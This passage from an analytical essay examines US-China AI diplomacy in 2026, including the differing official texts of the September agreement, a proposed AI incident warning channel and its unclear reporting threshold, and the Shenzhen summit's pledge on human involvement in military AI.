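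The session took place within the trade talks, so the same negotiators dealt with both AI safety and chip controls. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, which would have made it hard to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep the two subjects separate.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he wrote publicly that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail.

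But in the Chinese account of their meeting, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and that people must keep control of it. Misuse had been the main American concern at Geneva. Trump, who had called fears about AI a hoax earlier that month, reportedly replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, and Chinese officials had good reason to report Trump's most cooperative remarks.

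Domestic politics probably explains some of the difference between Trump's posts and Bessent's proposal. A president who has promised not to regulate AI can still let his treasury secretary negotiate a warning system, especially if it places no duties on American companies.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House then published its list of what the two governments had agreed, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI.

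| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
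| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limits on development or use | None | None |

The passages are so similar that the two sides must have negotiated most of the wording. The main difference is what they call the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's official list uses "AI" throughout.

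The American name is weak evidence that the White House now holds the frontier theory. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, including systems far less capable than people, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot. The ambiguity does little harm in a dialogue, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty, because a ban on developing "SI" might cover every AI system or only systems that nobody has built.

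The agreed text also leaves out the topics each side had emphasised, including non-state actors, misuse, human control, chips and access to models. "Risks and benefits" is broad enough for American officials to discuss hackers and for Chinese officials to discuss development. The two governments could accept the phrase without agreeing on what AI is for, but they left the agenda open. China afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

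The two countries also disagree about who should make rules for AI. After the summit, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations to take the lead, and in July it launched its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries. Some Chinese analysts fear that a close arrangement with Washington would make China look like part of a two-country club and weaken its claim to speak for developing countries. So both governments had reasons to keep the deal small that had little to do with how much they valued frontier AI.

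Taiwan may have helped the summit more than it hindered it. Before Xi arrived, a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion in arms sales to the island, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Trump had earlier called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". The delay may have improved the mood, but there is no public evidence that either side made concessions on Taiwan in return for anything on AI.

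### A warning channel with no agreed threshold

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but its value depends on details that the governments have not published. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover rapid warnings, human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

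An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network, and officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it deliberately. Suppose Washington would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, and would send a false one, claiming an accident, in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. The estimated chance of an attack then falls to about 10 per cent if a warning arrives and rises to about 63 per cent if none does.

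Suppose the two governments have never agreed on what to report, so Washington sends a warning after only 20 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks. A warning would still be reassuring, but most accidents would come without one, and the estimate would then be about 34 per cent, almost where it started.

The channel therefore requires agreement on what counts as an incident, but not on what AI is worth. If the threshold is clear, however, China might treat silence as a sign of attack when the American company had simply not noticed the accident. Warnings also show a rival what a model can do and may reveal a weakness in a network. Weisiger's argument about crisis hotlines suggests that a government angry about something else may not answer.

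### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, days after the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition. He also rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

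The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's words and "super intelligence" for Trump's, so China had not adopted the name that the White House said both sides had accepted.

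The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

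"Involved" could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person sets the rules beforehand. Under the first meaning, the promise would rule out air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and neither military is likely to give those up. Under the second, it would probably change very little. Even if the two countries agreed about the value of AI, it would still be unclear which meaning their leaders intended.

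The clearest result of the dialogue so far is the incident channel, which Bessent proposed at the September session and both governments accepted within days. The second session was still due on 17 November. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen two days later mentions neither the session nor the channel.

### Why narrow items moved

The items that advanced required little of either government. None required the United States to sell chips, China to stop releasing models, or either country to admit inspectors. Each side could also accept them for its own reasons. For example, an American official worried about a runaway superintelligence and a Chinese official worried about hospital networks would both want early warning of an AI agent that had escaped human control.

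The public record contains no proposal from either government to limit AI development. Trump opposed limits, and Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, the loudest of which came from American companies. Trump may have been right that China also wanted to leave the pace of development where it was. The talks therefore do not show whether two governments with different theories of AI value could agree on a cap, because neither government seems to have wanted one.

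The timing of progress in the talks fits changes in American interest better than changes in chip controls. Talks stopped when a new administration did not want them and returned to the agenda within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Chip controls fit only some of the events. China complained about American restrictions at Geneva, where the two sides agreed on little, and the United States had loosened its rules on the H200 chip a few months before talks resumed in 2026. But it tightened its controls just before Shenzhen, and the leaders still reached some understandings there.

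Distrust may explain the form of the agreements better than their timing. Experts on both sides have discussed cooperation on testing models, but Chinese experts are likely to reject any inspection of a model's weights, code or training data. Promises that neither side has to verify avoid that problem.

### First steps or a ceiling

Some Chinese experts see the narrow agreements as a beginning. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects promising after the Beijing summit, which it credited with putting AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

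Small agreements could plausibly lead to larger ones. To run an incident channel, officials have to define a serious incident, name the people responsible and learn whether the other side reports honestly, all of which a treaty would also require. Bessent's plan to discuss how to assess models before deployment could go further, because governments that compared their tests might eventually agree on which results should delay a release. Amodei proposed a similar progression to the Security Council, from simple bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, to verification and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts and have not yet attempted verification.

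Others think the narrow agreements are about as much as the two countries can or should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted an exchange of technical methods precisely so that it would not turn into arms control. Many Chinese observers doubt that American promises will last, because Congress or a later president could abandon a deal and then accuse China of breaking it. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would keep tightening its controls (Asia Times, 2026), and it tightened them again in November.

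The pessimists also argue that the narrow items succeeded because they avoided the hard parts of a restraint agreement. A government can warn its rival about an accident without giving up any advantage in frontier AI, so a working channel would be only weak evidence that the same governments could enforce a cap. Leaders could also cite the channel as proof that they were dealing with the problem.

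The 2026 agreements are too recent to show which view is right, but what followed the older nuclear statement supports the pessimists. Eighteen months after Biden and Xi agreed to it, Sun was still calling for detailed red lines and controls, and the two governments had held no formal talks on AI risks since.
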